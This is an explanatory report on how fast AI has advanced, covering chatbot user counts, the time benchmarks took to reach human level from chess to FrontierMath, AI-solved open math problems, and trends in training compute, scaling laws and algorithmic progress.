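Meta AI reached a billion users in less than half the time ChatGPT needed because Meta put it inside WhatsApp, Instagram and its other apps, so people didn't have to hear about it, find it or sign up. If three billion people use an app and a third of them tap the assistant's button at least once a month, even by accident, the assistant has a billion monthly users. Meta has not published a user total for Meta AI since May 2025.

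Google has a similar advantage with Android phones and its search engine. Samaa TV reported that in mid-2025 the Gemini app had over 450 million monthly users, while AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, had about two billion. Many AI Overviews users had only searched for something and were shown a summary.

PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* reports that Gemini had 950 million monthly users by July 2026. That was roughly double its count a year earlier. Outside estimates are lower. Sensor Tower put Gemini at 662 million for May 2026, about a quarter below the 900 million that Google announced that month. Using the same method, it estimated 1.1 billion for ChatGPT.

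The other counts are smaller and less certain. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing gives 117 million monthly users for Grok as of March 2026, but does not explain how it counts people who use Grok inside the social network X. Anthropic publishes no total for Claude. Sensor Tower estimated 245 million monthly users in May, while PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* cites 56 million for the second quarter. Claude was clearly growing fast, though. Similarweb estimates its mobile app went from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later.

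Competition therefore explains some of ChatGPT's slowdown. The Information also attributed the slowdown to a backlash against GPT-5, which OpenAI introduced in August 2025. Growth in the total number of chatbot users may have slowed less than ChatGPT's, but adding up the companies' figures would not show whether it did, because many people use more than one chatbot and would be counted more than once.

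### What surveys found

Surveys avoid double counting because they ask people directly. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. They compared this with older government surveys, in which about 20% of people used a personal computer in 1984, three years after IBM introduced its first one, and about 20% used the internet in 1997, two years after it opened fully to commercial traffic. At work, however, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the personal computer.

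These comparisons, like the one with Facebook, depend on the starting date. Hobbyists had bought personal computers before 1981, and programmers had used GPT-3 before ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues counted from the first mass-market product in each case, which is reasonable but not the only choice.

The survey also found that 28% of US adults used ChatGPT, more than any other chatbot. That is around 75 million people, or roughly a fifth of OpenAI's count of weekly users worldwide at the time. The two figures are compatible, although some of the people in the survey who used ChatGPT did not use it every week.

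PYMNTS reported that more than 54% of US adults were using AI by January 2026, up ten points in a month. Habits seldom change that quickly, so some of the jump probably came from the survey itself. Even if 54% is right, the share of Americans using AI had grown by only about a third since late 2024, while ChatGPT's worldwide user count had more than doubled, so most of the new users must have been in other countries.

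### What people use ChatGPT for

Chatterji and colleagues used language models to categorise about 1.1 million messages, each from a different conversation, so that no researcher had to read them. All the messages were sent from personal accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Around 29% asked for practical guidance, such as a training plan or help with homework. Writing requests and searches for information each made up 24% by the end of the period. Two-thirds of the writing requests were to edit, translate or summarise text the user supplied.

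Programming, a subject of many capability tests, made up only 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year, mainly because existing users changed their habits rather than because new users had different ones.

The mix of users did change. In the first months, about 80% of active users whose names suggested a gender had typically male names, but by June 2025 the figure was 48%. People under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that people over 35 had since increased their share in nearly every country. It also describes pictures and other media as the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages, though the share was already just over 7% in mid-2025.

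### Why user growth is weak evidence of capability

ChatGPT was free and ran in a web browser on phones and computers people already owned. A personal computer cost well over a thousand dollars in 1981, and using the internet at home in 1995 required a computer, a modem and a subscription. Bick and colleagues' comparison therefore measures how cheap and easy each technology was to try as well as how useful it was.

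ChatGPT's user numbers grew much more abruptly than the underlying technology advanced. Developers could already pay to use similar models before ChatGPT came out, but the free website had perhaps 100 million users within two months of its launch.

User growth has not always matched capability, either over time or across products. ChatGPT's user growth slowed sharply after October 2025, while the length of tasks that AI could complete, as measured by METR, was doubling every few months. Meta AI was the fastest to reach a billion users, while Claude, whose best model led Artificial Analysis' index in November 2026, has a fraction of ChatGPT's audience.

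Paying customers are somewhat better evidence that people find the product useful. ChatGPT had more than 100 million of them by December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. News reports described this as double February's 50 million, but only the new figure includes business plans, according to Faisal's (2026) *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Including the 9 million business users that OpenAI reported separately in February, the total rose from about 59 million to 100 million, or 70% in nine months, while the number of weekly users rose by a third. Price also played a part, since OpenAI had expected a plan at $8 a month, compared with $20 for the standard plan, to bring in tens of millions of subscribers, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*.

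How much each person uses ChatGPT may be even more informative. Daily messages rose almost sixfold, from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later, considerably faster than the number of users grew. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages per user increased in every group, regardless of when its members had signed up. They attributed this to improvements in the models and to people slowly discovering things the models could already do. Message counts alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

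## How long earlier and recent AI systems took to reach human level

User numbers are poor evidence of how fast AI has improved, so comparing recent AI with earlier AI requires results from tests of ability. These tests use different units that can't be converted into one another. Chess programs gain rating points, speech recognition programs make fewer errors per hundred words, and language models answer more exam questions correctly.

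We can compare progress across fields in years. One measure is how long programs took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. For a benchmark, we can count the time from its publication to the first program that matched people on it. The first measure starts when programs are weak, but programs may already be good at a task when somebody publishes a benchmark for it.

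### Chess

A chess program searches a tree of possible moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and picks the move with the best outcome it can force. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites an estimate that a computer must be about six times faster to search one level deeper. In experiments from the 1970s, each extra level added around 200 Elo points to programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less to stronger ones.

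If one player's Elo rating is $d$ points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

Chess beginners are rated around 800, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Grace found that the best programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades. At that pace, each year's best program would score 57% against the previous year's best and 95% against the best from ten years earlier.

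The first complete chess program, from 1957, played at about beginner level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match does not establish a higher rating. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) therefore dates superhuman chess to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2,902 on a Swedish rating list, above Kasparov's best rating of 2,851. Going from beginner to superhuman took 49 years, or 40 if Deep Blue's victory counts. The early ratings come from unsourced charts, so the starting date is rough.

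Chess programs kept improving at a similar pace after they overtook people. The top program on the Swedish list had a rating of 1,631 in 1984, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The top rating then rose by about 58 points a year until 2006, and by about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. Part of both gains came from faster computers.

*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that the chess program Stockfish gained about 675 rating points between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration. Testers run Stockfish on the same machine against the same opponent every time, so all of the gain came from better software. Grace attributed roughly half of the earlier gains to hardware, so software progress may have doubled in speed at some point, but ratings against a single opponent are not strictly comparable with ratings against many.

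### Go

Go has far more possible moves per turn than chess, so searching through possible sequences of moves works less well. The weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap, and one stone is worth about one amateur rank. Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The lowest and highest amateur ranks are 36 steps apart, which would take 36 years at that pace.

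The pace was uneven over short periods. In a Go contest that ran until 2000, the best programs played strong teenagers for prizes. The smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but did not change during a later three-year period.

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined a tree search with two kinds of neural network, one that suggested promising moves and one that estimated who was winning. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017 as the date of superhuman play. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May of that year, and in October a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Programs had passed beginner level by 1987, so AI took at least 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level in Go.

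### Speech and handwriting

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If somebody says "please call me back tonight" and the program writes "please call back to night", it has dropped "me", replaced "tonight" with "to" and added "night". That makes three errors for five spoken words, or 60%.

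Grace reports that in 2012 the speech researcher Roger Moore thought progress was levelling off at error rates of 20–50% for conversation. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had a similar impression of language and vision software. He thought its quality tended to level off well below human ability and then improve extremely slowly. He cited programs that extract facts from news stories. One was about 40% accurate in 1979, and 35 years later the best were about 65% accurate, though on different tests.

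Speech recognition began improving again within a few years. Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls, dates from 1992. In October 2016, Microsoft researchers reported that their program had an error rate of 5.9% on it, the same as the professional transcribers they had tested. IBM then measured 5.1% for human transcribers who worked more carefully, and Microsoft's program matched that in August 2017. Programs had taken about 25 years to reach human level on Switchboard. Most of the improvement that Moore had doubted came in the last five of those years, mainly because of neural networks.

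When MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, came out in 1998, a good convolutional network already misread only about 0.8% of the digits. A rough estimate for people was 0.2%, and neural networks got down to 0.23% in 2012. The improvement over those 14 years amounted to fewer than 60 errors on a test of 10,000 digits.

### Sudden jumps

AlphaGo and AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, seemed to arrive suddenly. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, examined how often technologies jump ahead of their trends. For each new record, AI Impacts calculated how many years early it came. For example, if the last record was 600 and the trend is two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress. If it comes after only five years, it is 95 years early.

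Of 38 trends, 20 contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 contained one equal to at least a century. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, for example, put message speed 2,085 years ahead of its trend. The researchers had picked trends that they expected to contain jumps, so such jumps must be rarer in technology as a whole.

Neither of the two AI trends in the collection jumped by ten years' worth of progress at once. Ratings on the Swedish chess list had no such jump between 1984 and 2018. In the ImageNet contest, the winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points the year before AlexNet, to 25.8%. AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4 points using only the contest's own photographs. That is about four years' progress in one, although a single year is a very short trend to compare it with.

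This method detects jumps but not changes of pace, because a trend can become steeper without any one record being far ahead of it. Book production in western Europe, for example, doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon afterwards.

### Benchmarks since 2016

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, drew a chart that became a popular illustration of fast AI progress. It puts several benchmarks on one scale by setting the first program's score to −1 and the human score to 0:

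$$\text{position}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{human score}}{\text{human score}-\text{first score}}$$

If the first program scored 40% and people score 90%, a program that scores 65% is halfway and is plotted at −0.5. The lines for older benchmarks take many years to reach zero, which is human level, while those for newer ones are nearly vertical. Kiela and colleagues concluded that reaching human level had once taken decades and now routinely took a few years. *Dynatask* (2022) puts the time at about one year for three language benchmarks, SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE.

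GLUE combines nine tests of language understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. When it came out in 2018, its creators considered it beyond existing methods. The table also includes three later benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, GPQA Diamond has science questions for people with doctorates, and FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

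| Task or benchmark | Count starts | Human level | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner level | 2006 | 49 years |
| Go | By 1987, beginner level | 2017 | At least 30 years |
| Switchboard (speech) | 1992 | 2017 | About 25 years |
| MNIST (digits) | 1998 | 2012, nearly | About 14 years |
| ImageNet contest | 2010 | 2015 | About 5 years |
| SQuAD (questions about a text) | June 2016 | January 2018 | 19 months |
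| GLUE | April 2018 | Mid-2019 | About 14 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | December 2023 | 39 months |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | No agreed human score | 94% after 22 months |

The time taken to reach human level fell steeply until about 2016 and has shown no clear trend since. MMLU took longer than either of the language benchmarks before it. But the later tests are much harder for people. Most adults can do well on GLUE, while few mathematicians could solve many FrontierMath problems outside their own speciality.

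FrontierMath scores rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Percentage points are a poor measure of that progress because, as Todd points out, going from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, give more weight to gains near 0% and near 100%, where only the hardest problems remain.

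Whether progress on FrontierMath accelerated in 2026 depends on which score is used for the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a starting score of 2%, or 24% if OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, is included. Starting from 2%, the log-odds of the score rose by 3.5 in 2025 and by 3.1 in the first nine months of 2026, an only slightly faster pace. Starting from 24%, they rose by 0.8 in 2025, so the pace in 2026 was about five times as fast.

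### Are the shorter times evidence of faster progress?

Benchmark designers usually want a test that current systems fail but later ones might pass, so the count of years to human level often starts late. For example, a chess program that starts at a rating of 800 and gains a steady 50 points a year needs about 42 years to reach Carlsen's record of 2,882. If the count had started with a benchmark published when programs were already rated 2,400, it would have been less than ten years at the same pace, and from 2,800 less than two.

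MNIST programs were close to human level from the beginning but still took 14 years to reach it, so a late start does not guarantee a short time. Language models today also get far more people and money than digit reading did in 1998, and researchers work hardest on whatever the popular benchmarks measure. Grace warned in 2013 that easily measured abilities may improve faster than the ones people care about.

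Another weakness is that the human standard differs between tests. Chess programs had to overtake the best player in history, ImageNet programs had to beat one trained annotator, and GLUE programs were compared with ordinary online workers. AI Impacts (2020) found that ImageNet programs took three years to go from untrained to trained human performance. But an untrained adult is excellent at recognising objects, so those three years cover a much narrower range of ability than the 49 years for chess.

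MMLU has two human scores. Online workers without special training got 34.5% right, and the benchmark's creators estimated that experts would get about 89.8%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in the original tests, so it beat the online workers before the benchmark was public, but no model reached the expert estimate for 39 months. Akhtar and colleagues note that human scores for many other benchmarks are missing or inconsistently measured.

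Beating people on a benchmark also may not mean that a model can do the same task well elsewhere. Kiela and colleagues describe a test in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The best models got more than 90% right on one standard set of examples. Researchers then asked people to write new examples that would fool the models. In later rounds, the models got no more than 50% of these right, compared with about 33% for guessing.

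Test questions can also leak into the training data, as some did with GPT-3, and a model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private questions, which should be less likely to leak, saturated about as readily as public ones. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence against leaks as a cause of saturation.

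AI systems have also become more general. Deep Blue could not play Go, and the best programs for Switchboard could not read digits, so each field needed its own team. Researchers now test a single language model on dozens of benchmarks without training it specially for any of them. When a new benchmark appears, the model may already have most of the ability it needs, so the time it takes to reach human level partly reflects how long people took to write the test.

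This makes the later times less comparable with the earlier ones, but generality is a major advance that none of these times measure. DeepMind's AlphaZero was an early sign of that generality in 2017, when it learned chess, Go and shogi with the same method. Given only the rules of chess, it surpassed Stockfish after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

### Unsolved mathematical problems

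Open problems in mathematics avoid several of these weaknesses. Mathematicians posed most of them long before language models existed, so nobody chose them to be just beyond a model's reach. They have no answer key that could leak. The human comparison is the whole profession's record over decades, rather than a few people's scores from a single session. Models could still solve every problem on a fixed list, but mathematicians keep adding new ones.

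The mathematician Ben Green has circulated a list of 100 open problems since 2018. According to *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, mathematicians solved 13 of them from 2019 to 2025, a steady rate of just under two a year. By August 2026, AI had helped solve one more and half of another, and three mathematicians had solved a further one. The pace then rose sharply across mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December.

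Some of this speed comes from working on many open problems at once. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and each result typically took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. It fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The results cover 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

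The model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried, so mathematics is far from saturated. The low success rate also suggests that it solved the easier problems first. If so, the number solved per month could fall even if models kept improving at the same pace, or rise again with the next model.

Contrary to the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, most of the 372 results were general proofs. Only 78 (21%) were counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching through many cases until one breaks a rule.

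Solved problems are hard to count because lists of them can be out of date. From January 2024 to August 2025, the maintainers of a website listing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved". Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some had been solved years earlier. Such mistakes are less likely with famous problems, because solving one would be big news.

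Problems also differ in importance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a new benchmark made entirely of unsolved problems, which mathematicians sort into tiers by significance. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for them, some practical.

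AI's progress in mathematics can also be compared with its progress in chess, starting from beginner level in both. Leech and colleagues recall that in 2021 every AI system struggled with simple primary-school word problems. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed 16 months later. Language models thus took about five years to go from beginner level to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, around a tenth of the time AI took in chess.

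The starting date is open to dispute here too, because in the 1950s researchers wrote programs that proved simple theorems. Those programs did not develop into today's models, but counting from them would mean that AI took longer to reach human level in mathematics than in chess. The five-year figure describes only how fast one kind of system improved.

Mathematics may also suit AI unusually well because a program can check a proof, which gives reinforcement learning a reliable reward. In August 2026, before most of the famous results, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* compared several fields and found no general speed-up. Reports of security flaws in software had risen sharply. The project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, disclosed 36 flaws by late June, compared with nine in all of 2025.

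Optimisation software showed no such change. This software finds the best plan, such as a timetable for an airline's crews, under many constraints. Grace found in 2013 that some of these programs roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. Gurobi, one of the leading products, became only about 1.4 times as fast over its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025.

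## Computing power, data and better algorithms

Chess programs improved through faster computers and better software. Language models did too, but their developers also spend several times more money on computing every year.

### Training compute since 1952

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected figures for 123 notable AI systems and found that training compute doubled about every 20 months until around 2010, and about every six months after that. The earlier pace roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so researchers were mostly using the better computers of the day. Since then, training compute has grown far faster than chips have improved. The 20-month estimate is based on only 19 systems and could be 17 to 29 months, while the six-month estimate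 is based on 72 systems and could be 4 to 9 months.

From late 2015, a few companies trained much larger models, beginning with AlphaGo. The compute used to train them doubled only about every ten months, though Sevilla and colleagues chose which models to include partly by intuition. The estimated doubling time depends heavily on which models are counted. One earlier analysis found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Another found more than two years between 2018 and 2020, because GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. Epoch AI leaves two AlphaGo programs out of its trend for the largest models because most of their compute went into simulating games.

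Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The highest estimate for any model, according to Our World in Data, is about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, about two billion times as much as for AlexNet.

The record for training compute has grown more slowly recently. Epoch AI estimated about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. The figure for GPT-6 Astra, 14 months later, is less than twice as high, while fivefold annual growth would have made it 6.5 times as high. The slowdown may be real, but about half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate, so larger training runs could be missing.

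Companies now seldom publish their training compute, so researchers estimate it. One method, explained in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the training time. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. Each chip can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, which would give a total of $10^{26}$ if none of them waited for data. If they worked at 40% of full speed, the total was $4 \times 10^{25}$. Another method counts the operations needed for training, which are about six per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the corrections. With 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens, that comes to $3.8 \times 10^{25}$.

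### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Using the hardware method, Epoch AI attributes 40% of the growth to larger numbers of chips, or 48% when it counts only the top five models at any time instead of the top ten. It attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and most of the remainder to faster chips.

Growth in training compute can also be divided into higher spending and more computing power per dollar. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth.

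Training runs cannot keep getting longer at the same pace. They have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but a company that waits can start with better chips and methods. Suppose the release date is fixed, and chips and methods together improve 4.05-fold a year (1.35 for chips and 3 for methods, in Epoch AI's estimates). A run of $T$ years is then worth

$$T \times 4.05^{-T}$$

which is highest when $T = 1/\ln 4.05$, or 8.6 months. A longer run would lose more by starting early than it gained from the extra time. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach this length around 2027, though the date could fall anywhere from 2025 to 2029. Without the contribution from longer runs, fivefold growth would drop to about 3.6-fold, unless companies added chips faster.

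### Scaling laws

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. Developers fit the formula to many small models and use it to plan a large one, which they can usually afford to train only once. The textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* describes teams risking a year of computing time on such a prediction.

The best-known example comes from Google DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

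$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is that from having too little data. The fitted values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

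They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is

$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

Since compute is proportional to weights times tokens, ten times the compute allows $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times as many of each.

| Compute | Weights | Tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above 1.69 |
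|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 0.247 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.175 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.124 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.088 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the avoidable loss, so halving that loss takes about 100 times the compute. Reductions of equal size require progressively larger increases. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.072, and a second drop of the same size would take about 35 times as much compute again. Developers therefore have to keep multiplying their inputs to keep improving.

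The formula also showed that many models had too many weights for their data. GPT-3 had learned from fewer than two tokens per weight, while Chinchilla learned from 20. DeepMind had trained its earlier Gopher model, which had 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. Training Gopher took nearly as much compute as training Chinchilla, but its predicted loss is 1.99, and Chinchilla beat it on most tests.

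In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reported errors in the fit. They read the data points off a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula, getting $E = 1.817$, $A = 482$, $B = 2{,}085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$. Margins of error as narrow as those Hoffmann and colleagues reported would have required more than 600,000 training runs. With the corrected values, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, and ten times the compute lowers it to 1.92. Returns still diminish, but the new values fit the advice of 20 tokens per weight much better than the old ones.

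A small drop in average loss can correspond to a large gain in ability. Most tokens in a text are easy to predict, so even a big improvement on the few that require knowledge or reasoning barely lowers the average loss. The scaling law predicts the loss but not which tasks a model will be able to do.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to track how much compute the best method needs each year to reach a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for image classifiers. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted a statistical model to many ImageNet results and estimated that the required compute halved every nine months,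 with a range of 4 to 25 months, so the two estimates are compatible.

For language models, Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added time to the scaling law:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N e^{gt})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{ht})^{\beta}}$$

"Algorithmic progress in language models" assumes that after $t$ years of better methods, a model performs as though it had $e^{gt}$ times as many weights and $e^{ht}$ times as much data. From versions of this formula fitted to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023, it estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is 2.8-fold progress a year, close to the threefold figure that Epoch AI uses.

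Multiplying this algorithmic progress by the growth in training compute gives the growth in "effective compute". If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic progress is threefold, the largest models of one year would perform like models trained with the previous year's methods and 15 times its compute. The uncertainty is large, since compute growth of four- to sixfold and algorithmic progress of two- to sixfold give anything from 8 to 36 times. In the original Chinchilla formula, even fifteenfold growth removes only about a third of the avoidable loss each year.

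The multiplication assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed one improvement at a time from small modern models and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. The improvements they tested cut compute by less than tenfold, and they estimated that others from the same period added less than another tenfold. The earlier study's method implied a saving of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

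Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress when they compared transformers with older recurrent networks at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. For example, if the older design needs six tenfold increases in compute to gain what the transformer gains in five, the transformer is ten times as efficient after five tenfold increases and 100 times as efficient after ten. By extrapolating their results and combining them with published ones, the researchers could explain a total saving in compute of about 6,900-fold for the largest models. Progress had been far slower for small models.

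If this is right, the gains from better algorithms depend partly on growth in compute. Companies that had never enlarged their models would have gained little from the transformer, and slower growth in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress. However, much of the 6,900-fold saving is extrapolated from small experiments to models far larger than any trained in them.

Developing new methods may also require compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, cites some evidence for this but calls it a key uncertainty. Experiments certainly use a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that final training runs were a small share of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax.

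### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In early 2025, many people thought pretraining had stopped making models much better. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) cited growing evidence that it "may be hitting a wall". Outsiders could not easily check, because AI companies kept their training losses secret.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding AI's advances, because other methods mostly harness what a model learned in pretraining. It includes the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on computer code from OpenAI that they had not trained on. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence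 post*, 2026), equivalent to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under the Chinchilla formula, the decline should slow over time, because each further multiplication of compute by the same factor reduces the loss by less.

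In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an explanation that requires no new source of progress. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing capacity at once. If so, the steep line mostly shows OpenAI catching up, and the pace will not last. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) concludes only that pretraining has not plateaued, and would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help to settle the question.

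The data may also exaggerate the bend. Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports a concern that the figures do not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that there was little test data. The recent drop seems too large to dismiss, but the figure of seven may be less precise than it sounds, because it comes from a short period at one company.

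### Reinforcement learning and time to answer

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which happens later.

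In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among models with downloadable weights, capability at a given pretraining loss rose 52% as fast as the capability of the best open models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. So about half of the best open models' progress came from something other than lower pretraining loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

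Reinforcement learning provides less feedback per unit of compute than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token of a text, while in DeepSeek's method it gets a single reward for a whole long answer. The advantage of reinforcement learning is that the model produces its own training data.

The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow unusually fast while it was a small share of the total. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a company can multiply that amount by 100 while only about doubling its total. After that, it can grow no faster than the company's total compute unless pretraining's share shrinks. Some of the progress since 2024 may therefore be a one-time gain.

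Reasoning models also use more compute to answer. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning does roughly 100 times as much work as one that writes a 100-token answer. Training compute doesn't include this work. *AI in 2030* predicts that a model will use about as much compute answering questions over its lifetime as it used in training.

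Epoch AI reports that capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. The speed of long answers also depends on memory and the connections between chips, and newer chips have improved in both. But *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Meanwhile, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

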